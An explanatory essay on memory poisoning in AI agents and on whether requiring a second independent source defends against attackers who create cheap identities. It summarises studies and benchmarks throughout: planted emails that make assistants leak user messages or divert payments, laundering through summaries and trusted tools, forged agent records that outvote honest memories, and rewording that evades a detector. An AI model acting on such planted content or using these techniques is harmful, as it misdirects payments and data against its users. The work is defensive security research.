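# Can independent sources be trusted as evidence in agent memory when identities are cheap?

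## Agent memory, poisoned memories and the demand for a second source

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading an inbox, searching a file store or sending a payment, and carries them out through software tools. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and that text is gone when the session ends. Developers therefore give agents *agent memory*, which is information that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have some form of it. An agent with memory doesn't have to ask twice for a customer's address, but it also keeps false statements. *Memory poisoning* means putting false or hostile content into that memory so that it affects what the agent does later.

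One proposed defence against poisoned memories is for the agent to wait for a second source before acting on a claim, as reporters and bookkeepers have long done. Whether this works for an agent depends on what it accepts as a second source, because an attacker can create email addresses, web pages and even other agents for almost nothing.

### From an email to a payment

Suppose an agent handles a company's supplier accounts. In March, while sorting the inbox, it reads an email, apparently from a supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent stores the new details. In April, a clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent finds the account number in its memory and pays. If a fraudster wrote the email, the payment goes to the fraudster.

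Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memories, write this cycle down as two operations around each session. Before session $t$, the system searches the memory left by the previous session for whatever bears on the user's request $x_t$, and places the result in front of the request:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The agent then works on the task. Afterwards the system updates the memory from $\tau_t$, the record of the whole session, including the request, the tool calls and everything the tools returned:

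$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The search $\rho$ and the update $U$ differ between products. In March the fraudster's text enters $\tau_t$ because the inbox tool returned it, and $U$ can turn it into a stored fact. In April the text influences the agent only through $M$. The email may have been deleted by then, and the fraudster doesn't need to do anything more.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes four common designs for agent memory. The simplest keeps the recent conversation and drops the oldest part when space runs out. A second cuts past conversations into chunks of 512 characters and fetches the eight that best match the current message. In a third, the agent maintains a list of facts, and the system shows it the whole list every time. The fourth uses another language model to reduce each exchange to short facts and reconcile them with the facts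 already on file. Reconciliation is useful when a supplier has changed banks, but it can also replace a correct account number with a false one when the supplier hasn't.

The stored entry can be more dangerous than the email it came from. Summarising may strip out the sender's address and the odd phrasing, leaving a bare claim, unless the system also keeps the memory's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what it was derived from. Das and colleagues point out that retrieved memories typically enter the system prompt, the standing instructions that models trust highly, whereas a freshly read email arrives as tool output. A claim can therefore gain authority by being stored. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the false fact comes back "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

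*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a poisoning attempt as successful only if it gets through writing, retrieval and use. An attempt can fail at any of these stages: the agent might not store the bank details, the April search might not retrieve them, or the agent might find them and still ask the clerk. The stored version doesn't have to match the email word for word, however, as long as it keeps the account number.

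### How well poisoning works

Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and had it read one malicious email, which planted a memory. The memory stayed inactive until the user brought up a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and then caused the assistant to send the user's message to the attacker. An automated search refined the emails over up to 40 rounds, and the team tested the best ones on cases it had not used in the search. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of test runs in which the agent does what the attacker intended. With 100 harmless sessions between the email and the trigger, the rate was 80% to 100% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design, and 15% to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Emails tuned against GPT-5-mini and sent unchanged to the larger GPT-5 succeeded in 70% of runs with chunk retrieval and in none with distilled facts.

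Those models are no longer the newest, and the simulated attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and memory design, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. Yang and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with five open-source memory systems. They added one poisoned passage to one tool result and let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. In 15% to 46% of the task sequences, depending on the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. When the passage was tuned to each memory system, the range rose to 30%–71%.

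A fuller memory helped. When the team first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory and mixed tasks from several domains, the range fell to between 0% and 45%, and no system went wrong on more than about 5% of individual later tasks. For the accounts agent, the range matters more than the per-task rate, because a fraudster needs only one misdirected payment.

Neither study closely matches the case of the supplier's email. Both planted instructions, but a false account number contains no instruction. The agent does its normal job with a wrong input. I suspect this makes the false number harder for a filter to catch, but these experiments don't measure that.

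Both studies also planted a single item, and Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning to future work. The results show that one source is often enough to mislead an undefended agent, but not what happens when a defence requires two.

Security organisations treat the problem as established. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its rankings of software risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten risks for agentic applications, a list compiled with input from more than 100 experts. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, describes a case from Cisco's research. A developer copied a code repository, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code offered to install the missing packages, and the developer agreed. Hostile content from the installation reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it survived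 new projects and reboots. Anthropic has since closed the path that Cisco reported.

That was a demonstration by researchers, as were most of the earlier cases involving ChatGPT and Gemini. There is less evidence of people doing this for gain. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants remember a business favourably, often as a trusted source. The companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effects varied by assistant and over time. Criminals have tried something similar. In May 2026, Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reported on malicious software packages that planted hidden instructions in the project files used to steer coding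 assistants.

None of these sources documents a payment diverted through an agent's poisoned memory. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan lists fake vendors among the things attackers want an agent to remember, but his worked example is a constructed case about travel bookings. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a company that paid the wrong account would probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, and Das and colleagues note that some memory designs leave no trace that a user can inspect.

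### Why ask for a second source

Reading the email more carefully won't settle whether the request is genuine, because suppliers do change banks. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make this argument about agent security in general in *Position*. One of them reviewed all 45 attack tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found for each a routine situation in which a legitimate user would want the same action. For example, one AgentDojo attack changes the recipient of a recurring payment, which a tenant would also do when the landlord's billing details change. One author's sense of what is plausible isn't a strong test, but the argument hardly needs one for bank details, because a genuine notice and a forged one can be identical except for the account number.

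A blunter remedy is to store nothing from any session that touched untrusted content. When Das and colleagues tried this, attack success fell to between 0% and 5%, but the agent failed every kind of task that required recalling something from a session in which it had read the inbox. An accounts agent under that policy would not remember real changes of bank any more than false ones.

Corroboration is meant as a compromise. The agent may remember the email, but it may pay the new account only if at least two independent sources support the details. This is appealing because a single email can no longer trigger a payment. Such a rule is a *corroboration gate*, and the number of independent sources it requires is its *threshold*, $k$, which is two here. Actual designs vary in what they count.

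### Identities, reports and evidence roots

The difficulty is establishing that sources are independent. A program can't look this up in its logs, so it has to count something else, and that count may not track independence.

A rule that demands a second source could count identities, reports or evidence roots. An *identity* is any label that the system treats as one source, such as an account, a cryptographic key, a web domain or an agent's name. A report is a separate statement of the claim. The rule needs to count *evidence roots*, which are the original observations or documents from which the reports descend.

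Suppose the fraudster wants to satisfy the gate. The agent now receives the new account number in emails from the supplier's supposed accounts office and a supposed sales manager, on a web page, in a document in a shared folder and in a message from a partner company's supposed purchasing agent. These five reports come from five identities, but all have one root, the fraudster's invention of the claim. A gate that counts identities opens at $k = 2$ and would also open at $k = 5$.

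| What happened | Identities | Reports | Roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email gives the new details | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four colleagues forward that email to the agent | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A fraudster repeats one invented claim under five names | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The agent stores one email as three separate notes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| An email arrives, and a clerk phones the supplier on a number from an old contract | 2 | 2 | 2 |

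The colleagues who forward the email aren't being dishonest, but forwarding produces the same counts as the fraud. If the first email was forged, four honest people have now vouched for it, and the fraudster needed only one address.

Reports can also multiply inside the memory. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned content spread beyond its original entries in all five systems, for instance when an agent acted on a poisoned memory and the system then saved a record of that session. In one system, A-MEM, entries derived from the original poison were present in about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison, and in 63% after the team tuned the attack. Several entries that agree can look like an established practice, and a gate that counted entries would treat these derived entries as separate sources.

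Good provenance records would expose the echoes and the forwarded emails, because the system handled the copying and could have logged it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory can cause a payment without supporting it, so a log might accurately show that five messages led to the transfer and still give no reason to believe the account number is correct.

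The fraudster's five messages are a harder case. He wrote them outside the system, so no log connects them, and they look like five roots to the agent. Identities and reports can be counted directly, but someone has to infer the number of roots from incomplete evidence.

### Sybil attacks

In a *Sybil attack*, one party secretly operates many identities so that a system treats it as many parties. These false identities are called *Sybil identities*. The computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term to computer security in 2002, in a paper that also proved how hard the attack is to prevent without a trusted authority to certify identities. Any system that gives weight to the number of parties is vulnerable, whether it counts votes, product reviews or sources for a bank account.

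Identities are easy to get because most of the systems that issue them were built to let strangers join. Many email providers offer free accounts. A domain name usually costs a few dollars a year, and the buyer can choose one that resembles a real company's. Microsoft found a prompt promoting a domain easily confused with a well-known website. It used to take some effort to vary documents convincingly, but a language model can now restate one claim as an invoice footer, a formal letter and a chatty reminder within seconds. A new agent may be just another copy of the same model with a different name and instructions.

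According to Expert Insights, the TrapDoor campaign spread more than 34 malicious packages, with over 384 versions and related files, across three public software registries. The packages posed as generic developer tools and security scanners. The attackers weren't trying to get past a corroboration gate, but a gate that treated each package name as a separate source would have counted dozens of sources.

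Raising the threshold does little about this. If it goes from $k = 2$ to $k = 5$, the fraudster has to send only three more messages. An honest supplier may find the higher threshold much harder to meet, because when a company really does change banks, only the company and its bank may have first-hand knowledge of the change.

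## How corroboration gates work and where they have failed

Whether a corroboration gate stops the fraudster depends on what it counts. Some proposed defences for agent memory count stored items that state the same value, some check whether the reasoning from several memories agrees, and some count only sources whose identity the system has authenticated.

### Counting items that agree

The simplest gate accepts a value once two stored items give it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a rule of this kind, which approves an action if any supporting item looks harmless or if at least two items give the value. The accounts agent would pay the fraudster under either condition, because a polite notice of new bank details looks harmless and he can send it twice.

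Louck uses the rule to represent trust-scoring systems such as SuperLocalMemory, a memory store that runs on the user's own machine, but SuperLocalMemory itself works differently. It scores each agent that writes to the memory from 0 to 1 (Bhardwaj, 2026). An agent gains a little trust for consistent writes and loses more for contradictory ones or for sudden bursts of activity. An agent that falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. In simulations of 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended near 0.95 and a persistent poisoner at 0.05. An agent that behaved well for the first 100 operations and then turned malicious ended at 0.25.

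Those numbers are for attackers who keep one name. A new agent started at 0.67 in the simulations, well above the cut-off, so a blocked attacker who can register again regains write access. The supplier fraud doesn't require a new identity, because the agent that writes the false account number into memory is the company's own accounts agent, which has an excellent record.

Other designs weigh reports instead of counting them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it by Bayes' rule when a report comes in. The basic update treats each report as 99% reliable, so with two candidate account numbers, every repetition of the false one multiplies its odds by 99. Judging reliability from wording is also risky, since a confidently phrased falsehood was rated 0.96 reliable. Singh then capped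 each report's reliability according to its source. Flooding the memory with false reports had worked every time against naive memories, but it never worked against the capped version. The cap depends on knowing the true source, however, and Singh's prototype doesn't track content that reaches the memory through a trusted intermediary.

### Agreement among memories

A-MemGuard, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, looks for a majority in the agent's reasoning. When a request arrives, the system retrieves several related memories, four by default. The model considers each memory separately and explains how it bears on the request. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, $r_i$, and measures how far that chain departs from the whole set. It discards memory $i$ if

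$$d(r_i, \{r_1, \ldots, r_K\}) > \theta$$

where $K$ is the number of memories retrieved and $\theta$ is a chosen cut-off. The discarded chain goes into a second store of "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles a past failure.

Suppose in April the accounts agent retrieves the one forged notice and three records of past payments to the supplier's old account. Three chains lead to the old account and one to the new, so the system discards the forgery. It would probably discard a genuine notice as well, because when a supplier has just changed banks, only one message supports the new account while years of invoices support the old one.

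In a health-records task, Wei and colleagues report that attack success, measured at retrieval, fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of runs that ended with the attacker's outcome fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. In question answering, that share fell from 28%–54% to 18%–43%. The ICML 2026 version of *A-MemGuard* reports a headline reduction of over 95%, which fits the retrieval figures better than the final outcomes.

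When the team raised $K$, the number of memories retrieved, from two to eight in the health-records task, final attack success fell from 42% to 4%. The extra memories were mostly honest. Wei and colleagues explicitly assume that only a small fraction of the store is malicious, because attackers have to be stealthy. If most of the retrieved memories come from an attacker, the same comparison protects the attacker's entries and discards the honest ones.

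Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted A-MemGuard to a benchmark with five ways of corrupting memory formation, and ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Average attack success fell from 58.8% to 50.6%. That was the lowest average among the five defences they tried, but most of the drop came from attacks that only changed the order of genuine experiences. Against fabricated evidence, attack success fell from 66.2% to 63.9%, and against false memories written directly into the store it stayed at 31.7%. In a very small test, *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) found that A-MemGuard caught 7 of 14 poisoned entries but also blocked 8 of 10 harmless ones.

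### Flooding the store until the forgeries are the majority

In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) attacked the honest-majority assumption with a method called FARMA. It forges the agent's records of its own past work, such as a note that it has already completed a safety check. For the accounts agent, the equivalent would be a note that it had already confirmed the new account with the supplier. FARMA's attacker has more access than a fraudster who can only send email, because he can write to the memory, for instance through a compromised plugin, and can label his entries as the agent's own verified work.

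The attack begins with three forged records and adds more in rounds, of which there were ten in these tests. Each new record cites the earlier forgeries as precedent. As forgeries accumulate, the agent becomes more likely to retrieve one. They also change what counts as normal, so a check for outliers no longer finds any. The attacker needs no language model, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of entries.

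| Task | Success with no defence | Success against A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Importing health records | 100% | 100% |
| Answering questions | 52% | 46% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs. The health-records result was the same for three models and for a more compute-intensive version of A-MemGuard in which a language model judges the entries. The drops of six and ten points in the other tasks are within the margin of error. The attack was weaker in those tasks even without a defence. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute this to the evidence the agent had when it decided, such as search results or product listings. They expect yes-or-no decisions, including approvals of financial transactions, to be more vulnerable.

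The experiment may exaggerate how easily forgeries can become the majority. The clean runs used for comparison started with an empty memory, which suggests that the forgeries had little honest history to outnumber. A real accounts agent would have years of payments on file, but the attacker needs a majority only among the handful of entries that the agent retrieves.

Karamchandani and colleagues also proposed SENTINEL, a defence that scores the wording and structure of entries for signs of forgery. It reduced FARMA's success rate to between 0% and 6%. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, then had a language model reword the forgeries, and the success rate against SENTINEL returned to the undefended level on all three models they tried. Cryptographic signatures didn't help either, because the compromised plugin had permission to write and so its false entries carried valid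 signatures.

A separate log that only the agent's trusted code could write did work in Rahman and Kim's tests. The agent could skip a safety check only if the log recorded that the check had already run, and no forged memory got past this rule. If the accounts agent had such a log, a forged note about a phone call to the supplier would have no matching entry. An attacker could add any number of notes to the memory without adding anything to the log. But the log couldn't confirm that an account number was right, and it protects only the decisions that the developer connects to it.

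### Three laundering routes

Louck's design applies the same idea to the origin of a stored value. It must first deal with *laundering*, which means changing or relaying untrusted content so that it appears to come from a trusted origin. Louck describes three ways an attacker who controls only outside content can do this.

The agent's own summary is one of them. It turns the fraudster's email into a note that looks like the agent's own knowledge. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when a model condenses outside content without instructions to track sources. In scenarios based on the AgentDojo benchmark, 96% to 100% of the resulting memories presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. They tested small open models, and a better prompt might help. But *Compaction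 Laundering* (2026) documents the same loss of source information in released coding agents, which have to summarise long sessions to continue. So the problem isn't confined to agents with a dedicated memory feature.

An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat his content. If the agent passes the fraudster's letter to the company's document reader, the account number comes back as output from an approved tool. A system that looks only at the last step would record the document reader as the source.

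The attacker's remaining option is to manufacture corroboration by planting several untrusted items that agree, like the fraudster's five messages in the previous section.

### TMA-NM: authority tied to origin

Louck's system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), uses a monitor outside the language model to label every memory when the system writes it. The label depends on the channel through which the content arrived, not on its text. The agent may act on content from the user or a trusted tool, and it may use its own notes to inform its answers. It may not use outside content, such as a web page or an email, as the basis for any consequential action, including making payments, changing settings and sending data out.

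The monitor then marks a tool's output as untrusted if anything the agent passes in is untrusted. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, however neutral it sounds. The monitor can apply this rule without inspecting the tool's internal workings. Tool output counts as trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative sources and all its inputs were trusted. This will sometimes mark good information as untrusted, which Louck accepts in order to never mark untrustworthy information as trusted.

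An agent can act on an untrusted value only if two independent *trusted principals* confirm it or the user authorises the specific action. A trusted principal is a person, tool or registry that the operator has authenticated and allowed to confirm values. Louck's example is an internal registry and confirmation from a bank. The user's authorisation works once, for one tool, one value and one amount, so approval to pay one account cannot be used to pay another.

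Finally, the monitor records writes, confirmations and decisions in a log. Each entry contains a cryptographic hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The log helps an auditor find a mislabelled source later, but it doesn't block anything.

When the agent proposes to pay the invoice in April, the monitor works through Louck's Algorithm 1:

1. It takes the value that matters for security, which here is the account number.
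2. It collects the retrieved untrusted memories that support this value. It finds the note from March, which inherited its status from the email.
3. If there were no such memories, it would allow the payment.
4. It looks for independent trusted principals that confirm the number. The supplier register still lists the old account, and the bank's service doesn't confirm the new one, so it finds none.
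5. If it had found two, it would allow the payment.
6. If the clerk had authorised this exact payment, it would use up that authorisation and allow the payment.
7. Otherwise it refuses.

The fraudster's four extra messages would all appear in step 2, where they enlarge the set of untrusted memories that need support. However many there are, they can't add to the count in step 4, so creating more identities doesn't give the fraudster's claim any more support.

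If the supplier has changed banks, the payment can go through once the register and the bank both confirm the new number. Until then, the system asks the clerk for a one-time confirmation. It may usually have to ask, since few parties know firsthand about a change of bank. Louck does not settle how often two independent trusted sources exist for routine actions.

The fraudster can also succeed by deceiving the clerk. Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the channel through which users authorise actions, but a clerk who has read the same forged email may use that channel to approve the payment in good faith. Xu and colleagues, whose defence also relies on confirmations, explicitly leave this kind of deception outside their main threat model.

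Another weakness is that step 3 requires corroboration only when an untrusted memory supports the value. Suppose an employee has already copied the fraudster's number into the supplier register. When the agent looks up the supplier's account there, every input to the query is trusted, so the false number is labeled trusted too. If the agent retrieves nothing from the original email, step 2 finds no untrusted memories and the payment goes through based on a single source. The two-principal rule limits the damage from a bad register only when something else has marked the value as untrusted.

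### The theorems and their limits

Louck supports the design with three results about a simplified model of writing, retrieving and acting. The model orders authority from untrusted, through the agent's own notes, to trusted. A defence $D$ assigns one of these levels to each memory $x$. Louck calls the defence *malleable* if some sequence of laundering steps $L$ can raise the level without genuine consent:

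$$D(L(x)) > D(x)$$

The security condition is that a memory from an untrusted source can cause a consequential action only if at least $k$ independent trusted principals support it or the user gives new authorisation for that action.

Theorem T1 shows that a gate in the model is malleable if it decides based on a memory's content, or on a record of the memory's derivation that a change of content can break. Every such gate can reach a state that violates the security condition. In the counterexample, the attacker's content enters memory, and the agent paraphrases it and then acts. T1 proves that a successful path exists, but not that attackers will usually find it.

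Under T2, the security condition also fails if the monitor doesn't fix the origin at write time. Under T3, a gate is not malleable and always satisfies the condition if it fixes the origin at write time and makes exceptions only for $k$ independent trusted principals or a fresh user authorisation.

A program called a model checker established these results by checking every state the model can reach, which for T3 meant 3,270 states. The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and $k = 2$. Louck also had the checker start from every state that satisfies a stronger condition, including states the system would never reach, and confirm that no single step breaks that condition. Louck then argues by hand that the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. There is not yet a complete machine-checked proof for systems of any size.

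The model's assumptions matter more than its size. In the model, an agent can act on a memory only when the security condition already holds for that memory, so T3 is close to true by definition. The check is still useful because it rules out ways to bypass the condition, such as a paraphrase that changes the origin label. But the model assumes that the labels are correct and the principals are independent. If the supplier register and the bank's confirmation service both copied their data from one spreadsheet, the model could not represent that dependence. It also doesn't cover FARMA's attacker, who writes his own source labels.

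### The benchmark

Louck tested the design on eight models from six companies, among them GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. The scenarios covered 12 areas of work, including finance, payroll and healthcare, and ended in actions such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. Louck ran each model 24 times on a direct attack and 24 times on each of the three laundering routes. Louck also measured how often each defence approved legitimate actions that had proper corroboration.

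Besides the count-based trust score, the comparison included a lineage defence and an information-flow defence. The lineage defence records which memories derive from which and blocks those with a visible untrusted ancestor. The information-flow defence tracks trusted and untrusted data within a session.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundering succeeds | Corroborated legitimate action approved |
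|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score with count | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information flow | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Every defence in the table is a fixed rule that either permits a type of attack or blocks it, and models vary only in how often they attempt the harmful action. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 74% of runs through summaries, 68% through tools and 61% through manufactured corroboration, an average of 68%. The trust score permits all three types, so its average is also 68%. Lineage blocks only manufactured corroboration, which reduces that rate to 0 and the average to 47%.

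The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that models will act on laundered memories if nothing stops them. It gives weaker evidence about products that resemble the losing rules, partly because its trust score greatly simplifies Bhardwaj's system. Its information-flow rule treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted, and *PerMIT* (2026) notes that the rule's failures don't show that every deployment of this approach would fail. Louck also tested a stricter lineage rule, which refuses when the record is inconclusive. It stopped attacks made through summaries but allowed 74% of those made through tools, and it blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

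A real content detector, with a language model as judge, did better than the fixed rule, but stopping more attacks meant blocking more legitimate actions. Louck had the judge score each memory for maliciousness and varied the score at which the system blocked it. At settings that blocked no legitimate actions, at least 26% of laundering attacks succeeded. Reducing attack success below 5% required blocking at least two-thirds of legitimate actions.

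Outside the main benchmark, TMA-NM also stopped every attack in 4,032 runs covering blatant, disguised and specially adapted attacks, compared with a 31% success rate without a defence. The adapted attacks put false claims of verification inside the untrusted text, but the monitor ignores such claims. When Louck let the agent work over several turns, it acted on the poisoned value in 62% of undefended episodes and in none with the monitor. Louck also connected the monitor to Mem0, a widely used memory product that rewrites what it stores. The labels survived the rewriting because the monitor keeps them in its own record. The monitor reduced attack success there from 50% to zero, and the system approved 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as without the monitor.

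Louck then removed the mechanisms one at a time. Attack success returned to the undefended level without labels fixed when a memory is written. Removing the log changed nothing. Attack success stayed at zero without the corroboration path, but the agent's success on its proper tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

That last result is the most important one for corroboration gates. TMA-NM keeps the fraudster out by refusing to act on untrusted content, not by requiring corroboration. Corroboration is an exception to that refusal, made so that the agent can still use legitimate outside information. Any mistake in deciding who may corroborate therefore makes the system less safe than it would be with no corroboration.

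### An attacker with no trusted identity

Louck also varied the threshold $k$. The next table shows how many of the legitimate actions the system approved automatically for each $k$ and each number $m$ of independent trusted principals available to vouch for the value.

| Threshold | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 3$ | $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | all | all | all | all |
| $k = 2$ | none | all | all | all |
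| $k = 3$ | none | none | all | all |
| $k = 4$ | none | none | none | all |

The system approves an action exactly when $m \geq k$. With $k = 3$, for example, a genuine change of bank would always go to the clerk if only the register and the bank could confirm it.

In the same test, attack success was 0% at every threshold, including $k = 1$, which Louck labels insecure. One trusted voucher would have opened the gate at $k = 1$, but the attacker had none. The monitor ignored the untrusted items he planted, however many there were. An attacker with no votes fails at any threshold above zero, so the test doesn't distinguish good thresholds from bad ones. There were only 18 runs, but more of the same kind wouldn't help.

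The 0% shows that the monitor kept its labels through summaries, tools and several turns of work, and that the gate then ignored the untrusted items. This is a real improvement over the count-based gate, which let all the laundered values through, but it does not show that two independent sources are enough. Xu and colleagues likewise say that their own 0% holds under stated assumptions about provenance and risk labels, and they do not claim universal robustness.

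Whether $k = 2$ is sensible depends on how hard it is to become, deceive or take over a trusted principal. In a separate test by Louck, attackers had compromised some of the principals, and the rate was sometimes above zero. The accounts agent's security depends on who may confirm a supplier's bank details. If the operator accepts any registered business partner as a trusted principal, a fraudster can register two companies, and Algorithm 1 will count both in step 4.

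## What agreement between sources proves

Two people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, which is why it makes sense to ask for a second source. Bayes' rule shows how much that source is worth. Suppose the accounts agent starts with no view on whether the supplier's new account number is genuine, so the probability is 1/2, and each source judges the question correctly with probability $p$. One favourable report raises the probability to $p$. If another source checks for itself and agrees, either both are right, which has probability $p^2$, or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. The probability that the number is genuine is then

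$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

If two sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p = 0.7$ and their errors are independent, their agreement raises the probability that the answer is right to $p^2/(p^2 + (1-p)^2) = 0.845$. If the second source only copied the first, it would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 0.70.

Each additional independent report multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$, so even weak sources add up quickly. Five independent reports at $p = 0.7$ raise the probability to 0.986, while one report plus four copies leaves it at 0.70.

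Reports against the claim matter as much as reports for it, because only the margin counts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula for a panel of advisers who are each right with probability $p$. If the majority leads by $d$ votes, it is right with probability $1/(1 + (q/p)^d)$, where $q = 1 - p$. At $p = 0.7$, an 8–6 split gives 0.845, the same as two advisers who agree. Corroboration gates tend to count only supporting reports. In Louck's algorithm, a supplier register that still lists the old account adds nothing to the count, but by this formula it would cancel out a confirmation from an equally reliable source.

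The formula also requires the sources to be independent in a particular sense, with nothing connecting them except the fact they describe. Honest sources agree more often than chance would predict because they are describing the same fact. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, show that two testimonies about a crime can be independent in the ordinary sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. Two are better than one if the crime "screens off" each testimony from the other, meaning that someone who already knew what happened would learn nothing from one witness about what the other will say. For the accounts agent, the supplier's real bank account should be the only reason that two sources give the same number.

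### Why the reports can't settle it

A copy and an independent check can be identical on the page. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, builds a theory of corroboration on this problem. Let $\Theta$ be the fact in question, $R$ the reports that a system has already accepted and $Z$ a new report. Bara calls $Z$ an epistemic Sybil if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already has $R$. The definition doesn't depend on who sent the report or why, so a colleague who forwards the fraudster's email without checking it produces an epistemic Sybil, and so does the fraudster when he writes again from another address.

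Bara's main theorem is that no rule working only from the reports can be right about both copies and independent checks, even if it knows how reliable each source is. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose two reports both say that the account number is genuine. If one is a copy, the correct probability is $p$. If they are independent, it is $p^2/(p^2 + (1-p)^2)$. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, $q$. The two correct values differ by

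$$\frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

and any single number $q$ must be at least half that distance from one of them. The unavoidable error is therefore at least

$$\delta(p) = \frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[p^2 + (1-p)^2]}$$

A rule that picks its answer partly at random does no better, since the same bound applies to its average error.

At $p = 0.7$ the bound is about 0.072, and for two reports it never exceeds about 0.075 at any $p$. Even a bound this small matters, because a gate has to turn a probability into a decision. If the company wants to be 80% sure before it pays, a gate that pays when two reports agree will sometimes pay on a copy, and a gate that refuses will reject properly checked claims. Copying also matters more as the number of reports grows. At $p = 0.9$, the chance that five agreeing reports are wrong is about one in 59,000 if they are independent and one in ten if four of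 them are copies.

An agent can estimate how often agreement comes from copying and lower its confidence to match. If it thought copying as likely as not, the right probability for two agreeing reports at $p = 0.7$ would be about 0.75. This works on average when copying happens at a stable rate, but a fraudster can change the rate whenever he likes, and he has most reason to do so when the agent's estimate is low.

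Bara accepts that similar wording can be a clue that sources have a common origin, but it was a poor guide in his tests. Access to the original material doesn't necessarily help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents read one shared feed and then decided whether to believe a rumour. They accepted it more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

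### What more readers can add

Suppose the agent does know that several reports come from one document. Bara's "no-minting" result sets a limit on what they can add. If $E$ is the original evidence and $Y$ is any collection of reports produced only from $E$, then

$$I(\Theta; Y) \leq I(\Theta; E)$$

Ten summaries of the supplier's email can't contain more information about the supplier's bank account than the email did. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

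Dietrich and List (2004) worked out what this means for voting in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) assumes that each juror is right more often than not and that the jurors' votes are independent once the truth is fixed. Under those assumptions, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. But real jurors all hear the same evidence. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too, so the votes are not independent.

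In their model, the votes depend on the truth only through the evidence. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors can offset individual misinterpretations, but not misleading evidence. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence points the wrong way in 10% of cases. Then even a unanimous vote can't push the probability of guilt above 90%, however large the jury, so a court that requires 95% could not convict. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that the same limit appears when voters rely on a few imperfect sources instead of one.

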